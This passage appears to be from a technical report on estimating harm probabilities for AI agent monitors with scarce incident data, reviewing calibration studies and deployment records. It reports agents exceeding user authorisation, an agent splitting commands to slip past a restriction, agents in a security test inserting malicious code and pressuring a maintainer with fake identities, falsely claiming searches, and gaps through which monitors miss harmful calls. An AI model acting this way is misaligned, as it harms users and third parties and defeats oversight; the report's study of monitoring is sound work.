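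Manggala and colleagues tested hierarchical scaling on yes-or-no labels. They asked two language models, Mistral and Gemma, questions from five benchmarks and had them state their confidence, using two prompts. They grouped similar question-and-answer pairs automatically, and a third model judged whether each answer was correct. Their main method fits the hierarchical line, then sorts the scores within each group into bins and gives every score in a bin the average fitted value. The table shows the average calibration error within groups on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, over the four combinations of model and prompt.

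| Method | Calibration error within groups |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| Platt scaling, one line | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Separate bins for each group, no line | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| One shared line, then bins in each group | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Hierarchical lines, then bins in each group | 0.15 to 0.18 |

The bottom two rows show the effect of the hierarchy alone. In the four comparisons, the hierarchical version's error was at most 0.011 lower, and in one case it was slightly higher. The version with one shared line averages values from that line within each bin, so it doesn't learn from the labels that one group's answers are less reliable than another's. Its large advantage over plain Platt scaling must therefore come from the binning or from the way the experiment measures error.

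The study also had far more labels than a monitor's developer would. The default bin contains at least 50 labelled answers, and the theory behind the method requires 300 to 500 per bin to guarantee an error below ten percentage points. For a monitor with a base rate of 0.05%, a ten-point error would be 200 times the base rate.

### Protection against very large errors

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, worked with much smaller samples. They wanted to know whether a classifier is equally accurate for two groups of people, such as men and women, when only a few cases have labels. Their method recalibrates the scores with the labelled cases, then uses the recalibrated scores of thousands of unlabelled ones to estimate the accuracy for each group. The map is beta calibration, which has three parameters:

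ln( q / (1 − q) ) = c + a·ln(s) − b·ln(1 − s)

where s is the raw probability. When a equals b, this is a Platt line on the log-odds scale. Each group has its own a, b and c, which vary around shared values. Ji and colleagues also tried the version with a = b and found little difference.

They compared this hierarchy with separate Bayesian maps for the two groups, using four kinds of classifier and ten pairings of a data set with a grouping. With ten labels, the separate maps had the smaller error in 19 of the 40 comparisons and the hierarchy in 18, with three ties. Most differences were small.

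The hierarchy helped most when the separate maps failed badly. The table shows the worst case, a naive Bayes classifier that predicts re-arrest for a violent crime, with men and women as the groups. The errors are in the estimated difference in accuracy between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Labelled cases | Labels alone, no scores | Separate maps | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.3 | 18.9 | 9.8 |
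| 20 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 8.7 |
| 40 | 12.4 | 30.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The separate maps got worse as the number of labels rose from 10 to 40, and from 20 to 100 labels they did worse than ignoring the scores. About a fifth of the people in the data set were women and just under half of all cases were positive, so 40 labels would include roughly eight women, of whom about four would be positive cases. The hierarchy kept the women's map close to the shared one.

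This is the best experimental support for partial pooling with single-digit counts, but it concerns an average. A group's accuracy depends on all of its scores, so a map can be badly wrong for the highest scores without changing that accuracy much. The experiment also had about as many negatives as positives in this case, whereas a monitor has thousands of benign calls for each incident.

A similar claim about model-based judges remains untested. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) proposes a hierarchical linear correction for language models that grade other models' answers against a rubric. Morandi argues that a new rubric with only five human-scored answers would benefit from data on other rubrics. But the experiment uses one rubric, 100 or 1,500 scored answers, an artificial judge, and scores from GPT-4 instead of humans, so it provides no evidence about pooling.

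As in the simulations by Phelps and colleagues, more data didn't make a straight-line correction more accurate when the true relationship wasn't linear. On a scale from 1 to 5, the corrected scores were off by an average of 0.356 points with 100 scored answers and 0.359 with 1,500.

Morandi also suggests raising an alarm when there is more than a 5% chance that a judge's slope is below 0.3, because its scores would then be nearly unrelated to quality. This check is sensible for a monitor as a whole, but not for each tool separately. A tool with one incident and a fitted slope of 1 has a standard error of 0.5, so the chance is 8% and the alarm goes off. With all five incidents pooled, the chance is about 0.1%.

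### Harm that differs in kind

Partial pooling assumes that the tools are similar enough for data on two of them to be informative about a third. This assumption can fail if harm is easier for the monitor to recognise with one tool than with the others. For example, a shell command that wipes a disk may look dangerous, while a harmful database query may be an ordinary query run on the wrong table.

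Suppose the database now has three incidents in 2,000 calls, and all three score around −6, like routine calls. The right slope for this tool is then zero, and the right probability is 0.15% at every score. With a standard deviation of 0.2 between tools, the three incidents get a weight of 32%, so the partially pooled slope is 0.68. A call that scores 2 then gets a probability of 12%, which is 80 times too high, and a routine call gets 0.06%, less than half the true value. The developer would need about 25 such incidents to bring the slope down to 0.2.

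A prior with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy prior from the simulations, lets an unusual tool depart further from the shared line. This helps only if the tool's incidents are strong evidence against the shared line, and one or two incidents rarely are.

Average results can hide the harm to unusual groups. In Raj's experiment, partial pooling made predictions worse for 28% of the raters, and Raj warns that people from underrepresented groups could lose most if they have few ratings and rate in unusual ways. The same problem arises when an agent has a rarely used tool that is much more dangerous than its others. Shrinkage pulls the tool's estimated probability of harm down towards the shared level, and the developer has few incidents that could reveal the mistake.

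### Too few tools

The estimate of the variance between tools depends on the number of tools as well as the number of incidents. If every tool's own estimate has the same variance V, and the true variance between tools is also V, the correct weight is one half. With two tools, however, Raj's method estimates the variance between tools as zero 52% of the time and pools the tools completely. This happens 39% of the time with three tools and 12% of the time with ten.

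An estimated variance of zero also makes the intervals too narrow, because the usual formula then treats the two tools as identical. In those cases, a nominal 95% interval for either tool's parameter contains the true value about 88% of the time. For a third tool with no data of its own, the interval contains the true value only 67% of the time, because it leaves out the real variation between tools. More calls to the same two tools would not fix the third tool's interval.

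A prior on the variance avoids an estimate of exactly zero, but with little data the prior strongly affects the result. Ji and colleagues multiplied the spread of all their priors by factors from 0.1 to 10. For one classifier and one pair of groups, the error ranged from 2.5 to 10.4 points with ten labels, depending on the factor, and from 1.4 to 2.3 points with 1,000 labels.

Sensible priors can also keep intervals from being too narrow when there are only two groups. In the same study, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference in accuracy 93% to 100% of the time with ten labels, and 92% to 99% of the time with 100 labels. Ji and colleagues found that the intervals tended to become too narrow as labels accumulated, probably because the beta map was not quite the right shape.

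### A bias that every tool shares

Partial pooling learns how much to trust each tool's data from the differences between tools. An error that affects all the tools equally doesn't appear in those differences. Suppose the reviewer misses half of all harmful actions, whichever tool the agent used. Then, on the log scale,

observed log ratio = true log ratio − 0.69 + random error

for every tool. The constant cancels when the model compares tools, so the estimated variance between them is unaffected. As more tools join the record, the interval for the shared level narrows around half the true rate.

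Zou and Liu state this as a theorem. If K sources have independent errors with the same variance, combining them divides the variance by K. If the sources also share a fixed bias, the combined estimate converges to the truth plus the bias, while the stated variance still shrinks as 1/K. The probability that the interval contains the truth therefore falls towards zero.

Their example is a developer who asks language models to suggest priors for a regression. They asked repeatedly, rephrased the question and used models from two companies. The errors in the suggested values had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. If K errors each have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their average has variance

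σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K )

If the answers have a pairwise correlation of 0.95, averaging 20 of them removes less than 5% of the variance. Asking a language model 20 times how much riskier shell commands are than emails would therefore provide little more information than asking once.

A monitor could have the same biases across tools if the developer uses one reviewer, one set of labelling instructions or one staged test set for all of them. The developer can detect these biases only with evidence from outside that process, such as labels from a second reviewer.

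### An infection model that recalibration could not fix

A medical study gives a real example of small counts in several groups. Phillips, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tested the PICNICC model in *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia*. For children with cancer who develop a fever while their white blood cell count is low, the model predicts which of them have an infection that laboratory tests will confirm. The study covered 1,159 episodes in seven data sets, three of which had only five, seven and nine infections.

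Phillips and colleagues assessed the model in each data set and combined the results by random-effects meta-analysis, which, like partial pooling, assumes that results vary around a shared mean. The model predicted 1.48 times as many infections as occurred (95% interval 0.87 to 2.1). One of the recalibrations they then tried used no pooling for the slope and complete pooling for the intercept: it multiplied the model's coefficients by each data set's own calibration slope but used the same average intercept for all of them.

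After this recalibration, the ratio was still 1.44. An average intercept can't correct the level in a hospital that differs from the average, and the estimated variation between data sets rose slightly. Phillips and colleagues call the remaining overestimate significant, but the ratio's interval, from 0.83 to 2.05, includes 1. For a new hospital, the ratio could range from 0.18 to 2.70.

The model's poor ranking was a more serious problem. The AUC fell from 0.72 in the original data to 0.59 in the new data, with an interval that included 0.5, the value for random guessing. The average calibration slope was 0.03, so the model's scores were almost no help in identifying which children were infected. Neither a pooled intercept nor separate intercepts could fix this.

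Part of the reason may be that the label mixed different kinds of harm. A confirmed infection could be life-threatening blood poisoning or a cold virus that a test happened to pick up. An earlier single-hospital study found an AUC of 0.71 for bacteria in the blood and 0.64 for all confirmed infections. A single label for all harmful agent actions could likewise obscure how well a monitor performs on each kind.

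Recalibration made the model less useful in practice. The model was meant to identify children at low risk, with a threshold of 10%. With a slope near zero, nearly every child's probability moved close to the average rate of confirmed infection, which was about a quarter of all episodes. Only 20 of 1,115 episodes fell below the threshold. The same failure in an agent monitor would have the opposite effect. With a base rate of 0.05% and a threshold of 1%, every call would fall below the threshold, and the developer would let them all run.

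## What records from deployed AI agents show

A developer needs three things from a deployment to refit a monitor's probabilities: incidents with their monitor scores, the number of benign calls around them, and some idea of how many harmful actions went unnoticed. AI companies and a government institute have published figures from real use or realistic tests, but each record lacks at least one of these.

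### Auto mode's 52 harmful actions

The closest match is Anthropic's March 2026 test of auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's riskier tool calls. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the benign calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. It also let through 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

Seventeen percent of 52 rounds to nine, and the exact 95% interval for nine out of 52 is about 8% to 30%. The count of nine is inferred from the percentage, though. The 6.6% miss rate for the classifier's first stage doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so the percentages may be averages over several runs.

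Auto mode gives a verdict instead of a score, so there is no line to fit. But it works in two stages, so each call has three possible outcomes. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, clears most calls. A slower stage reasons about the calls the filter flagged and either clears or blocks them. Subtracting the published error rates for the two stages gives the share of harmful calls and the share of benign calls that end in each outcome. Dividing the harmful share by the benign share gives the factor by which that outcome multiplies the prior odds of harm.

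| Outcome | Harmful actions | Benign calls | Ratio | Probability of harm if base rate is 1 in 10,000 | If 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage clears it | 6.6% | 91.5% | 0.07 | 0.0007% | 0.007% |
| First stage flags it, second clears it | 10.4% | 8.1% | 1.3 | 0.013% | 0.13% |
| Second stage blocks it | 83% | 0.4% | 210 | 2% | 17% |

A blocked call is therefore harmful about 2% of the time at the lower base rate and 17% at the higher. Anthropic gives no base rate. With the cost rule's 1% threshold, blocking is worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 20,000 calls is harmful.

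The small number of harmful actions makes the probability of harm much more uncertain for calls that auto mode allows than for calls it blocks. Across miss rates from 8% to 30%, the table's 17% for blocked calls stays between 15% and 19%, while the probability for allowed calls changes in proportion to the miss rate. The middle row is based on only five or six harmful actions. Its ratio of 1.3 suggests that a call flagged by the first stage and cleared by the second is about as likely to be harmful as any other call, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6.

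A reviewer could estimate the missing base rate by labelling only the calls that the classifier blocks. If 1 in 1,000 calls were harmful, the 10,000 calls would contain about ten harmful ones, and the classifier would block about eight of them along with about 40 benign ones, leaving about 50 calls to label. If none of the blocked calls proved harmful, the 95% upper bound would be three blocked harmful calls, or 3.6 harmful calls in 10,000 after allowing for the 17% that the classifier misses.

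The developer also has to decide which calls to count. Auto mode runs read-only calls and edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier. If four in five calls skip the classifier and all the harmful calls are among the rest, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 for all calls becomes 1 in 2,000 for the calls the classifier checks.

### Harm that nobody noticed

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused to approve the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier may do worse on those.

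A later experiment lets us estimate how much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the other counts follow by subtraction.

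| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A developer who took labels only from refusals would have 143 incidents, of which auto mode missed six, or 4%. It missed 11% of all 1,053 commands. In this experiment, labels from refusals would have understated the miss rate by more than half, because the commands that testers overlooked were also harder for auto mode, which missed 12% of them. Real overeager actions are subtler than these planted commands, so the size of the error could be different in deployment.

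Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. The same method can estimate how many harmful actions two detectors both missed. If testers and auto mode missed commands independently, the total would be about

143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978

The two together caught 943 commands, and the method estimates that they both missed another 35. They actually both missed 110. The estimate is too low because the two tended to miss the same commands, and two human reviewers would probably overlap even more in what they miss.

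Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A record built from refusals therefore contains too few incidents from long sessions, where the agent may have behaved differently. At the average refusal rate of 13.6%, five refusals would represent about 37 harmful actions.

Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show how common harm is in ordinary sessions, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they were. The comparison between the two modes is also valid only if the safety systems flag sessions equally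 well in both.

A count of blocked calls can't replace labels, because it includes false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if each session sends about 26 benign calls to the classifier, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would by itself produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions.

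### The same classifier on different cases

An independent test found a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent in auto mode 128 requests with a clear purpose but an ambiguous scope, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. Fixed rules defined which targets the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%.

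| Task | Unsafe actions | Share allowed | Safe actions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 53% | 57 | 11% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 93% | 4 | 25% |
| Deleting code branches | 22 | 77% | 10 | 20% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 75% | 40 | 33% |
| All | 142 | 81% | 111 | 20% |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. More than half of the unsafe actions involved deleting stored files. The agent often lacked the usual command for this, so it edited the file that listed the stored objects instead. Auto mode allows such edits without checking them, which accounts for 51 of the 115 misses. A recalibration map can't help with these edits because the monitor never scores them.

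Even among the actions it checked, the classifier allowed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Unsafe actions were therefore slightly less likely to be blocked than safe ones, with a ratio of 0.93, compared with about 210 in Anthropic's data. The classifier's verdict was very informative about harm in Anthropic's data, where a block adds 5.3 to the log-odds, but almost uninformative in the stress test, where a block subtracts 0.1. Changing the base rate can't account for this difference, because the base rate affects only the intercept.

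Ji and colleagues present their result as a difference in workload and don't claim that it contradicts Anthropic's 17%. The classifier's design helps explain the difference. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the output of the agent's tools, so it often can't determine whose job the agent is about to cancel. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect the classifier from malicious instructions hidden in that output. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier message from the user as consent.

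A deployment probably contains both kinds of harm. If a tenth of the harmful actions sent to the classifier resembled the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the miss rate would be about 22%. If half resembled the stress test, it would be 44%. A developer who takes the slope from either data set assumes a particular mix, and five incidents are too few to check that assumption.

Labelling errors also matter more in deployment than in a stress test. Ji and colleagues used a language model to label the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they reviewed. That much disagreement is tolerable when more than half of the actions are unsafe. But at the base rate in the constructed example, a grader that wrongly labelled 1% of benign calls as harmful would add 100 false incidents to the five real ones.

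### No severe alerts in tens of millions of sessions

OpenAI has monitored far more agent activity than either of these tests covers. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents, usually within 30 minutes of a session ending, and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, the complete records of an agent's work in a session. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system.

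Zero top-level alerts in 20 million trajectories still allow an upper bound on the alert rate, just as zero defaults do for a loan portfolio. The one-sided 95% bound on the expected number of top-level alerts is about three, or about 1.5 per 10 million trajectories.

But the bound applies to alerts, and the monitor may miss some severe cases. If it detects a share d of them, the bound on the expected number of cases becomes

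3 / d

The upper bound is six cases at a detection rate of 50%, 30 at 10% and 300 at 1%. If the detection rate could be zero, there is no upper bound. The record would be equally clean if the agents never schemed or if the monitor couldn't recognise scheming. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in real traffic.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence about d. IT Brief UK doesn't give the number of reports. If there were ten, the detection rate for cases of that kind would be at least 74% with 95% confidence, and if there were 30, it would be at least 90%. Like the planted commands, the cases that people report may be easier for a monitor to find. No real session reached the highest severity, so the reports provide no direct evidence about d at that level.

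Checking a random sample of sessions without alerts would also leave the number of missed cases uncertain. If reviewers checked 1,000 and found nothing, the upper bound would still be 0.3%, or 60,000 of 20 million sessions. Planting cases is a more practical way to measure detection, but the auto mode results show how much the measured rate depends on which cases testers plant. OpenAI's monitor made no errors in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

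Monitoring also misses some activity, less than 0.1%, mostly in local or custom setups. Out of 20 million trajectories, that could still be almost 20,000. If agents behaved worse in unusual setups, the clean record from standard ones would not show it.

The moderate alerts might be more useful for recalibration than the absence of severe ones. Even 200 confirmed incidents among them would give a far more precise slope than five would, if OpenAI kept a numerical score for each. But the fit would cover only the range that triggers alerts, because reviewers rarely see sessions that score below it.

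### Forecasting rates from an earlier model

OpenAI has also tested how well it can predict the frequency of rare misbehaviour before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour in those replies to forecast how often it would occur after release. They then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use. The study covers 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about tool use. Another language model assigned all the labels.

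These are mostly chat replies, so they can't supply incidents for an agent monitor. But the experiment uses about 1.3 million conversations to test whether a rate estimated in one setting holds in another.

Williams and colleagues smooth their rates so that a category with no cases doesn't get a rate of zero. For K cases in N replies, the smoothed rate is

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This is the posterior mean under Jeffreys' prior, a standard prior for an unknown proportion. It adds half a case where the uniform prior adds one. In the constructed example, the estimate would be 5.5 incidents in 10,000 calls. For a new tool with no incidents in 1,000 calls, it would be 0.05%, half the uniform prior's estimate.

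With no cases, the smoothed rate depends only on the sample size. Zero cases in 200,000 replies gives 0.25 per 100,000, while zero in 700,000 gives 0.07. The rate would appear to have fallen by a factor of 3.5 only because the second sample is larger. A developer who compares tools by their smoothed rates could similarly mistake a rarely used tool for a riskier one.

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of three.

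A small sample can't explain such a large error. In a simulation of 300,000 replies, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would be about five cases, and the exact Poisson upper limit for five is 11.67 cases, or 3.9 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that a perfectly realistic environment would have reduced the largest error for any category to a factor of about 2.5. An interval based on the number of incidents would not have accounted for the main source of error.

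The study compares its forecasts with a method that is itself a recalibration map. OpenAI regularly tests its models on difficult prompts that have previously caused misbehaviour. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line from the test failure rate x to the real rate q:

ln q = α·ln x + β

For rare events, ln q is almost the same as the log-odds, so this is close to a Platt line with slope α and intercept β. The fit used data from only three earlier models. The table shows the data for sexual content.

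| Model | Test failure rate | Real rate per 100,000 | Forecast from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 | 53.9 |

Among the first three models, those that failed the test more often happened to misbehave less in real use. Refitting the line to these figures gives a slope of about −0.96, so a worse test result produces a lower forecast. GPT-5.4 had the highest test failure rate of the four, and the line predicted about half its actual rate of misbehavior in real use.

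The line also failed for non-violent crime and extremism. GPT-5.4 had no test failures on help with non-violent crime, well below the three earlier models' results. Extending the line that far gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, none of the earlier models had failed the test, so the smoothed failure rates contained no meaningful information for estimating a slope. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, and the real rate was 4.6.

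The simulation had a smaller error than the line in six of the nine categories where both methods were available. It was also more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly worse. It did better than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. For a developer with few incidents, the last known rate can therefore be about as good as a more elaborate estimate, at least when little has changed.

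Williams and colleagues also show how to account for missed cases when a search finds nothing. They looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies and found none. If they had assumed that the search would find every case, the usual upper bound for a single kind would have been 0.43 per 100,000 replies. They instead assumed that it would reliably find only kinds that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the bound to 2.9 per 100,000.

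### Nineteen actions in ten runs

How many incidents a record contains depends on what counts as an incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

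AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left online. The table applies the earlier formula for the level's uncertainty (a standard error of 1/√k) to different ways of counting the same events.

| Unit | Count | 95% range, factor each way |
|---|---|---|
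| Action | 19 | 1.6 |
| Run | 10 | 1.9 |
| Model | 2 | 4.0 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 7.1 |

How many observations the record provides depends on what is being estimated. Ten, one per run, is a reasonable count for estimating how often such behaviour would occur in this challenge under the same conditions, although even that is too high because the agents were in contact with each other. For other evaluations, the record is closer to a single observation, because some of the causes were specific to this evaluation. These included faulty instructions that led some agents to believe there was no solution within the rules.

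The actions were spread unevenly across models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The overall rate of 8% of runs therefore doesn't describe any of these models well.

A monitor scores individual tool calls, and each of the 19 actions may have involved many of them. If a reviewer labelled every call in the attempt to insert malicious code, that single run could largely determine the fitted line. To check for this, the developer should remove a whole run at a time and refit, because removing one call would leave similar calls from the same run and hardly change the line. Clustering does not always matter this much. Ji and colleagues' agents attempted only about two actions per request, and the interval for the miss rate was almost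 the same whether the analysis allowed for clustering or treated every action as independent.

AISI's record is more complete than most because it used automated scans and experts to review all 122 runs, not just the one that first drew attention. Incidents can therefore be counted as a share of all runs. But the review began only because one agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

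### Incidents from a model no longer in use

A developer may need months to collect five incidents, and by then the agent, the monitor or both may have changed. OpenAI's data for GPT-5.1 cover only four weeks, because GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025. Incidents from the old system are useful only to the extent that the new one resembles it.

Changes to the monitor are easier to deal with. The developer can run the new monitor on the old incidents and benign calls, then refit the map to the new scores. Rescoring is necessary even if the new monitor is better overall, because the old scores can't show whether a particular call's score rose or fell. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode in 2026, the classifier caught about half of the synthetic attacks it had previously missed, but began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. Rescoring also requires logs that contain the information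 the new monitor uses. The newer auto mode classifier checks whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, and older logs may not include that information.

Rescoring doesn't help when the agent changes, because a new agent takes different actions. Williams and colleagues found 17.8 hateful replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4, while the rate of false claims about tools rose from 65 to 207. Some other rates fell. The rates also varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed between models, although updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent data, but a developer who keeps only the last month's incidents may have just one or two.

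Developers also change their systems in response to incidents. One of OpenAI's internal agents was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction, including splitting up its commands so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar cases rarer but didn't eliminate them. The incident is still a valid example of harm for estimating the slope, but counting it at full weight would make the estimated level too high.

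The ChatGPT data give a rough idea of how useful old incidents are after a model changes. Across nine categories of prohibited content and three changes of model, the median change in the real rate was a factor of 1.5. If such changes are normally distributed on the log scale, their standard deviation is about 0.6 and their variance about 0.36. The log of a rate estimated from about three incidents has about the same variance. If an agent's harm rate varies as much between versions, then any number of incidents from the previous version tells us no more about the new version's rate than about three incidents from the new version would.
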